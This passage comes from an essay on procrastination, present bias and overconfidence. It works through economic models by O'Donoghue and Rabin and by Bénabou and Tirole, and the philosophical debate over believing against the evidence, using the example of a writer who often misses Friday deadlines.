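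O'Donoghue and Rabin compare the reasoning of a sophisticated person, who foresees her own bias, to a prisoner's dilemma that two players repeat a fixed number of times. Each player expects the other to cheat in the last round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same logic rules out cooperation in every earlier round. They also prove that, in their model, a sophisticated person never acts later than a naive one with the same bias, because she expects less of herself and so waiting looks worse to her. Acting earlier helps with chores, which people tend to do too late, and usually hurts with treats, which they tend to take too early.

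Even a small bias can do great harm. Suppose a person gives later weeks 0.9 of the weight she gives the current one, a milder bias than the 0.83 that Augenblick and Rabin measured. A chore takes 10 units of effort this week and 10% more each week until week 20, when it must be done. Next week's effort always feels like 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 of this week's, so the naive person keeps putting the chore off and ends up doing 61 units. The sophisticated person does it in week 2, for 11 units, because she foresees that skipping that week would lead to a two-week delay, and 0.9 × 1.21 is more than 1. If the chore is replaced by a treat that starts at 10 and grows at the same rate, the naive person waits until week 19 and gets 56, while the sophisticated person takes it in week 1 and gets 10.

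### Acting too early

Foresight can also make someone do a chore sooner than she should. In another of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, a student has to write a paper on Friday, Saturday or Sunday. The paper will be worth 12 if she writes it on Friday evening and 18 if she writes it on Saturday or Sunday, but she'll miss a sports broadcast that she values at 3, 8 or 13, respectively. Saturday is the best day, with a net value of 18 − 8 = 10. But on Saturday she would give later payoffs half weight, so writing then would be worth 18/2 − 8 = 1 and writing on Sunday (18 − 13)/2 = 2.5, and she would wait. A sophisticated student foresees this and writes on Friday.

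O'Donoghue and Rabin call this "preemptive overcontrol". The sophisticated student gets 12 − 3 = 9, slightly less than the best result but far more than the 5 that the naive student gets on Sunday. Our writer would be doing the same if she sent in a thin article on Wednesday because she didn't trust herself on Thursday. Her editor might prefer the better article, but he would rather have the thin one than nothing. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's model, a sophisticated person always does at least as well as a naive one when the costs come first.

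The rule for treats has exceptions. Suppose the writer allows herself one night out this week and counts anything on a later day at half its value. Tuesday's dinner is worth 1. Wednesday's party is worth 10 at the time, but the lost work and hangover afterward are worth −16. Friday's concert is worth 3. The naive writer skips the dinner because she plans to go to the concert, which counts as 1.5. But on Wednesday the party is worth 10 − 8 = 2 to her, more than the concert, so she goes and ends up 6 worse off. The sophisticated writer predicts that she would go to the party, so she uses her night out on the dinner.

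### Confidence that makes up for weak willpower

A person can be wrong about how likely her work is to succeed, as well as about how she will behave. *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2002) shows how this mistake about success can cancel out present bias.

Suppose a project takes 30 units of effort now and pays 100 later if it succeeds, and a person gives later payoffs half the weight of immediate ones. She will start only if 50 times her believed chance of success is more than 30, which means a chance above 0.6. The day before, a chance above 0.3 was enough, because the effort and the payoff were both in the future and she discounted them equally. In general, if the effort is c, the payoff is V and later payoffs count for a fraction β, she starts if she thinks her chance is above c/(βV), though the day before she only required a chance above c/V. If her believed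 chance is between these two figures, she wants to do the project beforehand but not when the time comes.

The table compares someone who knows her true chance with someone who always thinks hers is 0.9. The results are valued by the earlier judgement.

| True chance of success | Value of starting | Accurate person | Person who believes 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 − 30 = −10 | Doesn't start, gets 0 | Starts, loses 10 |
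| 0.45 | 45 − 30 = 15 | Doesn't start, gets 0 | Starts, gains 15 |
| 0.8 | 80 − 30 = 50 | Starts, gains 50 | Starts, gains 50 |

When her true chance is 0.45, accuracy leaves her 15 worse off. She can also predict that she won't start, so if asked whether she will complete the project, she correctly says no. Her Brier score is a perfect 0, but she doesn't complete the project. The overconfident person scores 0.45 on average and completes it 45% of the time.

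Someone who gives later payoffs half their weight would do best to double every estimate of her chances. She would then start when twice her true chance is above 0.6, which is exactly when her true chance is above 0.3. Buehler's students, who were 74% sure of finishing by dates that 37% of them met, came close to doubling theirs. But a weight of one half makes the arithmetic easy and exaggerates the bias. With Augenblick and Rabin's weight of 0.83, an accurate person starts whenever her chance is above 0.36, so optimism can help only between 0.30 and 0.36, and never by more than about 6 units. The ideal is then to raise estimates by about a fifth. Someone who doubled hers would start anything with a chance above 0.18, including many projects that she would have rejected the day before. In this model, a little overconfidence helps with work that is barely worth doing, but the ideal amount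 is much less than people seem to have.

It also assumes that effort achieves more when ability is higher, so that a more confident person has more reason to try. But a person who thinks she is talented may try less if she only needs to pass. Bénabou and Tirole use this to explain why some people play down their past successes before a test, lowering their confidence to keep themselves motivated.

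### Choosing not to know

It's easier to avoid finding something out than to become overconfident on purpose. Suppose the writer is thinking of starting a book, with the same effort and payoff as before. She thinks there is a 10% chance that her idea is weak, a 30% chance that it's fair, and a 60% chance that it's strong. Her chance of success would be 0.2 with a weak idea, 0.45 with a fair one, and 0.9 with a strong one. Overall, she puts her chance of success at 0.695, which is enough for her to start.

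A friend in publishing offers to tell her which kind of idea it is. If it's weak, she will drop it and save 10. If it's fair, she will also drop it, but lose 15. There is a 10% chance that the idea is weak and a 30% chance that it's fair, so on average she would save 1 and lose 4.5 by asking, and she does better not to ask. If the two chances were reversed, she would save 3 and lose 1.5, and she should ask.

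Her belief is calibrated even if she stays ignorant, because if she started many books like this, 69.5% of them would succeed. The belief is less informative than it could be, but she isn't deceiving herself. She still benefits from it, so useful optimism doesn't have to be false.

A person who isn't confident enough to start can only gain from advice in this model, since she has no motivation to lose. Bénabou and Tirole show that if someone would rather not know, so would a more self-confident person in the same position. They mention psychological research in which people with high self-esteem were often more defensive, though the findings are mixed.

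The idea that people might use ignorance in this way comes from Carrillo and Mariotti's *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device* (2000). Their model concerns something that is pleasant now and may be harmful later, when learning about the harm is free. For example, suppose a drink gives a person 4 units of pleasure now and is equally likely to cause 6 or 14 units of harm later, and she gives later harm half weight. If she doesn't know which it will be, she expects 10 units of harm, which count as 5, so she doesn't drink. If she learns that the harm is 14, she still doesn't. If she learns that it's 6, it counts as 3 and she drinks, although beforehand she would have said that 4 units of pleasure weren't worth 6 of harm. So she can only lose by finding out. Carrillo and Mariotti prove that when a person in their model stops learning, she is better off than if she had learned everything,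 by the standards she has at every date.

Ignorance can also serve indulgence. *Strategic self-ignorance* reports an experiment with restaurant-style meals in which 58% of people chose to ignore free information about calories, and those at risk then ate significantly more. These diners seem to have avoided information that might have made them feel guilty, whereas Carrillo and Mariotti's drinker avoids information that might give her permission to drink. Someone who says she works better without looking at her record therefore has reason to check whether she actually gets her work done.

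People may also stay ignorant of their own self-control without choosing to. Christensen and Murooka (2019), in *Procrastination and Learning about Self-Control*, study someone who is unsure how much self-control she has and can spend time finding out. She may keep putting this off, as she does with her other chores, even if finding out takes nothing but time and would help her.

Some people go further and undermine their own performance so that the result won't reveal their ability. Bénabou and Tirole mention experiments in which people with fragile self-confidence chose to take a performance-impairing drug before an intelligence test. Similarly, our writer might start so late on Thursday that she couldn't judge from a missed deadline how fast she can write. In the model, this is worth doing only if it harms her less than the bad news would, and missing a deadline would harm her a lot.

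### Forgetting bad news

A person who has already received bad news can try to forget it, for example by throwing away a harsh letter and rereading the kind ones. But if she knows she does this, she also knows that her memories make her look better than she is.

Suppose the writer gets good or bad feedback on an idea, each half of the time, and that she always forgets the bad. Good feedback means a 0.9 chance of success and bad feedback means 0.45. Later, she can't tell whether the feedback was good or she has forgotten that it was bad, so she estimates her chance of success at the average, 0.675, and starts. When the feedback was bad, forgetting it gains her 15 units.

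But if good feedback means only a 0.7 chance, the average is 0.575, and she doesn't start. An honest person would have started after good feedback and gained 40. The forgetful person can't trust her good news, so she gives up those projects too. Bénabou and Tirole show that a person may get stuck in this kind of denial even though she would be better off always being honest with herself. They quote Charles Darwin, who wrote down any fact that contradicted his theories as soon as he came across it, because he had found that he forgot such facts more easily than welcome ones.

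These calculations assume that the writer corrects fully for her forgetting. Buehler's students attributed their late projects to temporary circumstances and stayed optimistic, which suggests that people correct only partly. Forgetting would then preserve more confidence than the calculations imply, and so lead people into more projects they should have avoided.

### Lapses as evidence about one's will

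A person may doubt her willpower more than her ability. In *Willpower and personal rules* (2004), Bénabou and Tirole argue that people can't fully remember the motives and feelings behind what they did, so they judge their willpower by their past actions. This gives them a reason to keep a personal rule, such as writing every morning at nine, because breaking it would lower their confidence in their own willpower.

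Suppose writing each morning takes 6 units of effort and brings a benefit of 8 later, and the writer counts all later effort and benefits at half. Today's benefit counts as 4, so she would rather skip. But suppose that if she skips, she'll conclude that she can't keep to her rule of writing every morning, and will give it up. Each future morning of writing is worth 8 − 6 = 2 before halving, so giving up three of them would lose her 6. Writing today is then worth half of 8 + 6, or 7, which is more than the effort of 6, so she writes to avoid what a lapse would lead her to conclude about herself.

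Her willingness to accept unflattering conclusions about herself helps here. If she could always find an excuse, a lapse would not be evidence of weak willpower, and the rule would not restrain her. The excuses that protected her confidence after seven missed Fridays would therefore weaken her rule. But once she has lapsed without an excuse, the same honesty hurts her. She correctly lowers her estimate of her willpower, and then has less reason to write tomorrow because she has less of a reputation with herself to protect. Bénabou and Tirole find that people with more self-confidence can achieve more self-control.

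Bénabou and Tirole also find that earlier control by other people reduces self-control. A writer whose editor stood over her every morning could learn from her record only that she writes when somebody is watching. Personal rules can also become compulsive, because a person who fears what a single lapse would reveal may never allow herself one, even when she has a good reason. Their examples are miserliness, workaholism and anorexia.

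### The pleasure of expecting an easy future

In all of these models, a false or incomplete belief helps a person only if it changes what they do. *Optimal Time-Inconsistent Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Papakonstantinou and Parker, 2016) instead treats optimism as worth having for the pleasure it brings, even though it makes people plan badly. Their earlier model of the planning fallacy does the same.

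Some optimism always helps in such a model because small errors near the best plan do almost no harm, while the comfort they bring grows in proportion to their size. Suppose the writer in the earlier example underestimates her six-hour article by six minutes. She does slightly too little on the first day, which adds 0.005 units of unpleasantness to the 18 she would otherwise have had, but the total she expects falls by about 0.6.

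In the 2016 model, a person first estimates how much work a task needs, then does some of it, and then finishes it. Before the work starts, the best belief is the most optimistic one possible, because no decision depends on it yet. Once she starts working, her belief affects how much she does, and it becomes less optimistic. Brunnermeier and colleagues point out that people do become less optimistic about their performance as the time for it approaches. They also expect that someone with a firm deadline can safely stay optimistic, because the deadline limits how much work she can leave until the end.

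Their argument that small errors do almost no harm assumes that she would otherwise have planned perfectly, which she doesn't if she also has present bias. If she gives later effort half the weight of present effort, she works two hours on the first day and four on the second even when she knows the job takes six, for a total of 20 units. Underestimating the job by six minutes then adds 0.14 units, about 27 times as much as the same error adds without present bias. The error does more harm because a procrastinator already leaves too much work for later, and optimism about the workload makes her leave even more.

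In this model, an accurate estimate is always best if her goal is just to finish the article with as little strain as possible. If her goals also include a pleasant Monday, some optimism is better. The main model leaves out disappointment, which would reduce what she gains from optimism.

In *Wishful Thinking is Risky Thinking*, Burgh and Melo (2024) offer a related model in which people choose flattering beliefs but lose utility by departing from the evidence. These people exaggerate the chance of the outcome they would like best, so they behave as if they enjoyed risk. A writer like this would choose an ambitious project that might establish her reputation over a safe one, even if the safe one were worth slightly more on average.

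### What gym members paid for their optimism

In Bénabou and Tirole's model, an optimist benefits because she starts a task that an accurate person would back out of. But people also use forecasts to choose contracts and make arrangements, often well before they face any temptation. An optimist's error then has no temptation to offset, and it only costs her money.

In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006) measured this cost at three New England health clubs, using three years of records on 7,752 members. People could pay by the month, pay for a year or buy a ten-visit pass at $10 a visit. Those who chose a monthly fee of more than $70 went 4.3 times a month on average and paid over $17 a visit. Eighty per cent of monthly members would have paid less for the same visits with ten-visit passes. Over their membership, members without a subsidy paid about $1,400 on average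 and could have saved about $600.

Members expected to go 9.5 times a month but averaged 4.17 visits. At $70 a month, 9.5 visits would have cost about $7.40 each, so the contract would have been a good one if they had gone as often as they expected.

Members who paid by the month paid more than annual members for the right to leave at any time, yet they were 17% more likely to stay beyond a year. On average, 2.31 full months passed between a member's last visit and cancelling. O'Donoghue and Rabin's explanation of the late report can't fully explain this delay, even though cancelling is a small chore. Two of the clubs charged nothing further to anyone who cancelled before the 10th of the month, so on the 9th, even someone who counts next month's $70 as $35 should be willing to write a short letter to avoid paying it. Perhaps members forgot the date, or still thought they were about to go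 back.

A sophisticated person might sensibly choose the monthly fee because each visit is then free, which makes it easier to go. The clubs didn't record how often people with passes came, so nobody knows how many visits these members would have made without the contract, and some may have exercised more in return for their $600. DellaVigna and Malmendier also consider pressure from sales staff, which could explain most of what they found. But neither explanation accounts for members expecting more than twice as many visits as they made. The first also can't justify fees paid for months after the last visit, since those buy no exercise.

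DellaVigna and Malmendier think the best explanation is that people overestimate their future self-control or their future efficiency, and it matters which. *Why Do We Procrastinate?* (2020) reports an experiment designed to distinguish present bias from optimism about future free time. Its results were consistent with optimism about time but not with present bias alone. If someone misses her plans because she keeps expecting more free time than she will have, overconfidence doesn't correct the problem. She needs to know how full her weeks usually are, and the experiment suggests that telling people about their own past choices can reduce procrastination.

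### Reminders people don't buy

Someone who overestimates her chance of following through will also see little need for help. Suppose sending an invoice on time is worth $100 to the writer, and a reminder would raise her chance of doing so from 50% to 70%. The reminder is then worth $20. But if she thinks she is 95% likely to remember anyway, she will value it at no more than $5 and won't pay $10 for it.

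Koehler and Poon found that a reminder made people much more likely to take part in a survey but barely changed their forecasts of whether they would. If people underestimate how much it helps to make an intention easy to carry out, they should pass up chances to do so. Koehler and colleagues (2010) tested this prediction in *Good Intentions, Optimistic Self-Predictions, and Missed Opportunities*, and their results supported it.

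*Great Expectations* (Wudarzewski, 2011), a University of Waterloo thesis, studied people who could sign up to return later and complete a task. A reminder typically helped them, but they took one only when it was free. Their decisions to sign up depended heavily on how desirable the task seemed, though this didn't predict whether they completed it. They gave too little weight to how long they would have to wait, which did predict whether they came back.

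A person with an accurate forecast would have bought the reminder, which would have helped her however she felt on the day. Knowing her true chances might still have reduced her motivation somewhat, as it does for Bénabou and Tirole's accurate person at 0.45. But she had more than one way to make up for that, and the reminder had fewer drawbacks than a false belief.

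## Whether to believe one will succeed against the evidence

In Bénabou and Tirole's model, an overconfident person can end up better off than an accurate one, but her belief is still a mistake. The philosopher Berislav Marušić argues that a belief like hers can be rational. He thinks a person can't seriously decide to do something without believing she will do it, and that she can rationally believe this against the evidence when doing it is up to her. His argument doesn't depend on confidence improving her chances.

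### The problem of difficult action

*Belief and Difficult Action* (Marušić 2012) describes a smoker who decides to quit. She throws away her cigarettes, tells her family that she won't smoke any more and moves her dinner reservation to the non-smoking section. But she has read in a medical journal that most ex-smokers try several times, often as many as eight to ten, before they quit for good. She has no track record of her own, no special incentive and no more than ordinary willpower. Her doctor, who knows all this, should expect her to fail.

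The smoker has the same evidence as her doctor. If she believes she'll succeed, she seems irrational. If she expects to fail, she can't sincerely tell her family that she won't smoke again, and it's hard to see why she would change the reservation. A couple who know the divorce rate and still promise to stay together for life face the same difficulty.

Three claims produce the problem, and each is plausible by itself:

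- If one has evidence that something is likely to be false, one shouldn't believe it.
- A decision is serious only if one believes that one will do what one is deciding to do.
- A promise is sincere only if one believes that one will do what one is promising to do.

The first claim is part of evidentialism, the view that what one ought to believe depends only on one's evidence.

Marušić argues that we can't avoid the problem by saying only that the writer gives herself a 30% chance of finishing by Friday, because people also believe things outright, and assertions and promises express outright beliefs. If a friend's train has a 66% chance of being on time, nobody who knows this can sincerely say "It will be on time." Saying "I'll be there, I promise" must take at least as much confidence as saying "I'll be there", so 66% isn't enough for a promise either.

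This argument is persuasive about promises, which are made to somebody else, but the writer may never tell anyone about her decision. For decisions, Marušić relies on two other arguments. First, someone who has seriously decided to do something plans, talks and acts as if she will do it, which is also how people behave when they believe something. Second, a decision is supposed to settle what she will do, and it can't if she thinks she probably won't do it. Hieronymi would object that whether to finish and whether she will finish are separate questions. Marušić accepts that someone can answer one without the other, but he thinks it is irrational to give them conflicting answers.

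### Intending, aiming and accepting

An obvious solution is to say that a serious decision requires an intention but not a belief that one will succeed. Bratman's forgetful man seems to be an example, since he intends to post his bills but isn't sure that he will.

Marušić objects that people normally express an intention by saying what they will do. If the writer also gave her view of the odds, she would say "I'll finish by Friday, and I probably won't", which is like saying "It's raining, but I believe it isn't." Keeping quiet about the odds wouldn't help, because her thoughts would still conflict. She can't act both as if she will finish by Friday and as if she probably won't.

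The writer could, however, say "I intend to finish, but I probably won't", which sounds sensible. Marušić suggests that "I intend" then expresses something weaker than a full intention. This seems forced, since she might turn down every invitation this week and still choose those words because she knows her record.

According to Rioux's *Hope*, Marušić also argues in *Evidence and Agency* (2015) that someone who intends to do something without believing she will do it could be led into bets that lose money whatever happens. Suppose the writer, acting as if she'll finish, pays $90 for a ticket worth $100 if she does. Then she thinks of her record and pays $70 for a ticket worth $100 if she doesn't. She has spent $160 and will get back $100 either way. But she makes the first bet only if her intention leads her to bet as though success were 90% likely. If she bases both bets on her record,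 she pays $30 and $70 for the tickets and breaks even.

Perhaps the writer is only aiming to finish. But aiming at something is less than deciding to do it, as Bratman's point about incompatible targets shows, and Marušić adds that people can aim at things outside their control. Or perhaps she accepts that she'll finish, which in Bratman's sense means taking it for granted for some practical purpose without necessarily believing it. If you invite your friend Caitlin to dinner, you might set a place for her and cook enough food even though she probably can't come. But you couldn't sincerely tell your son that she'll be there.

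The example shows that accepting something isn't enough for asserting it. But the host can't intend Caitlin's arrival, so the example doesn't show that a serious decision needs more than an intention to finish and a willingness to plan on finishing.

### Knowledge that doesn't come from evidence

Anscombe held that people know what they are doing, and often what they will do, without observing themselves. Someone who decides to go to the park knows from her decision that she'll go, not from the fact that she always goes on Wednesdays. If the smoker knows in this way that she will quit, her belief is hardly irrational.

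Marušić is sympathetic to this idea but denies that the smoker has such knowledge. Someone who does a long calculation correctly normally knows the result without any evidence about her own ability. If an equally good mathematician gets a different answer, she no longer knows it, even if she was right. Evidence that most people fail likewise takes away the knowledge that a decision might otherwise give. If it didn't, the doctor could also know that the smoker will quit just from knowing about the smoker's decision, and the statistics wouldn't matter to anyone.

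### Resolving only to try

A strict evidentialist can accept all three claims and conclude that people shouldn't make these decisions and promises. Marušić objects that this would rule out far too much, such as resolving to learn Chinese, to exercise once a week or to read all of Proust next summer. That conclusion also doesn't help someone who has already made such a decision or promise. A person who shouldn't have walked into a minefield may do best to stand still, and someone who shouldn't have promised to marry shouldn't necessarily leave their partner at the altar.

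He also objects that the evidentialist uses a prediction to settle a practical question. In his view, the odds alone can't settle whether to quit smoking, because that depends on what is good about quitting. This objection is less convincing, since the odds usually affect whether something is worth attempting.

Marušić thinks the natural compromise, resolving only to try, either changes nothing or gives up too much. If trying to quit smoking means not smoking even when one badly wants to, it's as hard as quitting, and the same statistics apply. If it allows a cigarette whenever one really feels like it, it's hardly a resolution. In an interview with Marshall, he gives the example of telling someone you love that you'll try to be faithful, which suggests that something besides your own choices might stop you.

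D'Cruz and Kalef (2015) disagree in *Promising to Try*. They argue that responsible people who see a significant chance that they won't succeed typically promise to try rather than promise to act. They discuss the disputed case of someone whose partner is about to go to war and who wonders whether to promise to wait.

Both sides can point to promises that fit their view. Marušić agrees that "I'll try to meet you at two" is a sensible promise if the train might be late. The writer's deadline is partly like the train case and partly like the marriage case, because a source can cancel on her and she can also put off writing.

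### Believing because the act is up to oneself

Marušić's own answer rejects the evidentialist claim. He first called this answer pragmatist and later Sartrean, after the existentialist philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre. Like Hampshire, he separates predicting what one will do from deciding it. He argues that if a person's reasons make it rational to decide to do something, she should also believe that she'll do it. The smoker may therefore believe something that her doctor shouldn't, even though they have the same evidence, because she can decide what she'll do and the doctor can only predict it.

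She may do this only if quitting is up to her, which means that if she fails, it will be because she stopped trying. Getting into Yale Law School isn't up to an applicant in this sense, because she can do her best and still lose to other applicants. Whether God exists isn't up to anyone either, so the argument doesn't support believing in God for the sake of the benefits. It also differs from the argument about James's climber, whose confidence helps him make the leap. The smoker's belief may not improve her chances, and it is justified by the value of quitting rather than the value of believing.

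Using the odds to avoid the decision would be a form of what Sartre called bad faith. As Rioux explains, Sartre's example is a gambler who has broken every earlier resolution to quit. He treats himself as an object with fixed properties when he concludes that he'll gamble again because he is a gambler.

People can't normally believe things at will, but Marušić points to an exception that the philosopher Richard Feldman noticed. If his head of department offered a raise to everyone who, 30 seconds later, believed that their office lights were on, Feldman would turn on his lights and then believe it. Marušić adds that by deciding to turn on the lights in half an hour, Feldman could come to believe that they *will* be on then. But Feldman's evidence supports this belief, because people who decide to turn on a light nearly always do. If he forgot seven times in ten, he might find it much harder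 to believe that the lights would be on.

### What she should do with her record

Marušić told Marshall that someone who made decisions without considering her chances would be stupid. He thinks she should use the evidence to judge how difficult something will be, but not to predict whether she'll do it. He imagines a marathon that assigns places by lottery. A runner has an 80% chance of getting a place and, if she gets one, an 80% chance of running. An observer would multiply these and give her a 64% chance of running. The runner herself should treat only the lottery as a matter of chance, and use the second figure to judge how much persistence she'll need.

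The writer's 30% can be divided in the same way. Suppose she missed two Fridays because she was ill or a source cancelled, and five because she put off writing. She was free to finish in eight weeks out of ten, and did in three of those eight, so her 30% is 0.8 × 0.375. On Marušić's view, the 0.8 is the chance that she'll be free to finish, and the 0.375 is a measure of how difficult it is for her to finish when she is. She may believe that she'll finish unless something outside her control prevents it, but she should still take illnesses and cancellations into account.

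Buehler's thesis students were late partly because they underestimated how long the work would take. The writer may likewise work every morning as planned and still not finish by Friday, because articles take longer than she thinks. If so, meeting the deadline isn't up to her in Marušić's sense, and his argument doesn't justify believing, against her record, that she will meet it.

If the smoker believes both that she'll quit and that she'll probably fail, she is as inconsistent as the people Marušić criticises for intending without believing. Marušić calls this a formidable objection. He replies that she shouldn't conclude that she'll probably fail, even though her evidence supports that conclusion. In the Gospels, Christ tells Saint Peter that Peter will deny him three times, and Peter insists that he won't. Marušić thinks Peter is right not to believe the prediction, even though it seems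 to Peter to come from God. He admits that this is uncomfortable and that some readers will take it as a reason to reject his view.

### Resolutions and wishes

The smoker's belief is motivated, and Bratman pressed Marušić on whether it is simply wishful thinking. Marušić replies that some wishful thinking is acceptable, as long as the act is up to the person and her desire to do it makes it rational. On this view, the writer shouldn't believe that readers will love her article just because she wants them to. She also shouldn't believe that she'll finish it if she has better reason to spend the week with her sick father.

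These conditions don't test whether she has really made up her mind. On Monday she has good reasons to finish, finishing is mostly up to her, and she feels determined, but all of this may also have been true in the weeks when she missed. If she was only wishing in some of those weeks, it is unclear how she could have told.

Marušić's best answer is that the writer could look at her own conduct. Someone who has seriously decided takes the first steps, drops conflicting plans and is ready to tell people. This separates a writer who cancels Thursday's dinner from one who merely looks forward to having a finished article. But cancelling the dinner is also evidence that she'll finish. The clearer it is that she has resolved to finish and doesn't just wish to, the less her belief that she will goes against the evidence.

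### Difficulty and the chance of failure

*From Outside of Ethics* (Vavova, 2018), a review of Marušić's book in the journal *Ethics*, raises a similar problem. Its main example, which is close to that of our writer, is someone who has kept about 30% of her exercise resolutions and is deciding whether to run a marathon. Vavova compares her with a superb athlete who always keeps her resolutions but can run only if she wins a lottery that gives places to 30% of entrants. Both have a 30% chance of running, yet it seems right for them to regard that chance differently. Vavova counts this in Marušić's favour.

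Vavova objects to Marušić's advice that a marathon runner consider how difficult the race will be, but not how likely she is to fail. If difficulty means effort, it is a poor guide to when a person needs to take precautions, because moving a heavy dresser may take great effort even if one is sure to manage it. If difficulty means the likelihood of failure, the runner is relying on the evidence that Marušić told her not to use. Vavova suspects that any other meaning that gives sensible advice in every case will lead to the evidentialist's conclusions by a more complicated route.

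Marušić says that someone with a bad record should do something different this time, to make her resolution more credible. Vavova answers that doing something different changes the evidence. If a writer arranges her week so that she is likely to finish, her belief that she'll finish doesn't go against the evidence.

The two views still give different answers in some cases. Suppose two writers have the same record and the same plan for finishing an article, but one needs the fee to pay her rent and the other is doing a small favour for a friend. The first may have good enough reason to commit herself despite the difficulty, and Marušić would then say that she should believe she'll finish. The second may not have good enough reason. An evidentialist would give them both the same chance of finishing, unless needing the rent makes the first writer work harder. The example makes Marušić's view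 look less attractive, because needing the money doesn't by itself make the first writer more likely to finish.

### Promising the editor

When a writer promises her editor an article, he may leave a page open for it. Marušić argues in *Promising against the Evidence* that her practical reasons partly determine whether it's rational for her to believe she'll keep her word. The editor doesn't share those reasons, and he knows her poor record. Marušić told Marshall that the editor may still believe her because he trusts her, which is different from treating her promise as evidence. Marušić adds that trust isn't always justified, and that the editor must consider whether she is trustworthy.

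Vavova doubts that one can judge whether somebody is trustworthy without judging whether she is reliable. If a stranger tells you that it's three o'clock, you might wonder whether he is honest, has good eyesight and can tell the time, and you would check the same things to find out whether he is reliable. An editor deciding whether to trust the writer will presumably consider the seven missed Fridays.

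A sincere promise may not require believing that one will keep it. Liberman holds in *The Mental States First Theory of Promising* that a promise to do something expresses a resolution to do it. The writer could then promise sincerely while giving herself a 30% chance of keeping her promise. But a sincere promise can still be wrong. Rioux argues that a promise invites the other person to rely on it, and that it's wrong to impose that risk on him when one isn't confident. This is a good reason for the writer not to promise on Monday, however firmly she has resolved.

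### Grit

Jennifer Morton and Sarah Paul defend a milder kind of optimism in *Grit* (2018). They argue that someone committed to a long-term goal may reasonably need more evidence than an impartial observer would before she concludes that she'll fail. Someone who lost confidence at every setback would give up many goals she could have reached.

A simple formula illustrates the idea, though their argument doesn't depend on it. An observer with no prior opinion might add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the writer's record, which gives 4 successes in 12, or 33%. A more committed writer might add six imaginary successes and two imaginary failures, which gives 9 in 18, or 50%. If she again meets three of her next ten deadlines, her estimate will fall to 43%, still above the observer's 32%.

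This allows the writer to be more hopeful than her editor, but not to believe outright that she'll finish. It also suits some goals better than others. A few early rejections are weak evidence about whether a book will ever find a publisher, but ten Fridays of the same kind of work are fairly good evidence of how the next Friday will go.

### Hope in place of belief

Rioux accepts the evidentialist claim but denies that a serious decision requires the belief that one will succeed. Her example is Betsy, who has a poor record with exercise but has decided to run a marathon. Betsy tries out training plans, runs with a partner and hires an expensive coach. She believes neither that she'll run the marathon nor that she won't, but says she hopes to.

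Rioux argues that Betsy has really decided to run the marathon because it would be irrational for her not to register, or to plan to enter a bicycle race on the same day. Someone who merely wished to run a marathon could do either without being irrational. This difference distinguishes a resolution from a wish without requiring any belief about success.

In the kind of hope Rioux describes, Betsy wants to run the marathon, believes that it's possible but not certain, and tends to focus on this possibility instead of letting her poor chances take up all her attention. She can do this without overestimating her chances. Focusing on the possibility helps her look for ways to succeed, which gives her a reason for hope that an observer doesn't have. Rioux thinks this explains what is right in Marušić's contrast between the smoker and her doctor. Believing that she will succeed, however, could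 make useful precautions seem unnecessary.

A harder case for Rioux is a smoker who resolves to quit for good after he falls asleep with a cigarette and almost sets fire to the house, endangering his children. If he tells his partner only that he hopes to quit, she may think that isn't good enough. Rioux replies that the smoker can't sincerely promise to quit until he has evidence that he will, and that he should instead say he has decided to quit for good, that it will be very difficult, and that he really hopes to manage it. This sounds better than hope alone, mainly because it begins with the decision.

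Whether hope helps people succeed is an empirical question. In Oettingen and Mayer's studies, people with more positive fantasies about success put in less effort, so dwelling on a good outcome can't be enough. Hope as Rioux describes it should also lead people to look for ways to reach that outcome, but she acknowledges that sometimes it won't.

### When the evidence supports success

In *The Promising Puzzle*, Brinkerhoff (2021) argues that promising against the evidence is always morally problematic but less common than one might think. A person's evidence often supports the belief that she'll do something even when she or many others have failed at it before. She may promise to do it if her evidence supports that belief, but otherwise she shouldn't.

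A person's own resolve is part of the evidence and might support success. A smoker may know that she is unusually determined, which general statistics about smokers don't reflect. Marušić rules this out for his own example of a smoker by stipulating that nothing distinguishes her from others who have made the same decision. In *Belief, Rationality, and Truth*, Ziska (2015) gives intentions less weight as evidence, arguing that when an act is up to us, they aren't such strong evidence that we must use them to predict what we'll do. He concludes that beliefs about our own intended actions needn't rest on evidence, but he doesn't claim that their usefulness justifies them.

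The writer's resolve doesn't set this week apart from the other ten, but she might have better evidence later in the week. Suppose she finished in three of the four weeks when she had a full draft by Wednesday night, and in none of the six when she didn't. Her evidence on Monday doesn't support a promise, but if she has a draft by Wednesday night, it will favour success. Even then, four weeks is a tiny sample, and 75% may be too low for outright belief.

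### The writer's 30%

| Position | Her chance of finishing, as seen on Monday | What she can tell her editor |
|---|---|---|
| Brinkerhoff | 30%, unless she has better evidence than her record | Nothing that amounts to a promise |
| Rioux | 30% | That she has decided to finish and hopes to |
| Morton and Paul | Somewhat higher, but falling with further failures | That she has a reasonable chance |
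| Marušić | She shouldn't settle the question by predicting | That she'll finish, if it's worth committing to and nothing outside her control prevents it |

Morton and Paul disagree with a neutral observer about how quickly the writer's record should change her mind. This is a disagreement about her chances, and it will shrink as more Fridays pass. Brinkerhoff and Rioux can agree on every probability, and they can also agree that the writer shouldn't promise on Monday.

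The dispute between Marušić and Rioux is partly about the word "belief". Both want the writer to make up her mind, to take her record as a warning and to treat finishing as something she can bring about. If Marušić meant no more than this by believing that she'll finish, Rioux could accept his view and object only to the word. Marušić might also say that if the writer misses her Friday deadline, the mistake is in what she did and not in what she believed, just as Anscombe's shopper makes a mistake in what he buys when he departs from his list. But we judge intentions that way, and Rioux already agrees that the writer intends to finish.

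A bet would show whether they disagree about more than the word. Suppose someone offers the writer a ticket for $50 that pays $100 if she finishes, and the money is too little to affect how hard she works. If she goes by her record, the ticket is worth $30 and she refuses it. If she believes that she'll finish, and has avoided concluding that she probably won't, she seems to have no reason to refuse, though accepting would lose her an average of $20 a week. If she refuses anyway and advises her editor to have another article ready, it's hard to see what her belief adds to her intention.

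## Whether to plan around one's own expected failures

A forecast can also help someone decide whether to take on work. Suppose the editor offers the writer a second article, due next Friday. He could instead give it to a duller writer who is never late. The first writer would write a better article, but judging by her record, she probably won't finish it in time.

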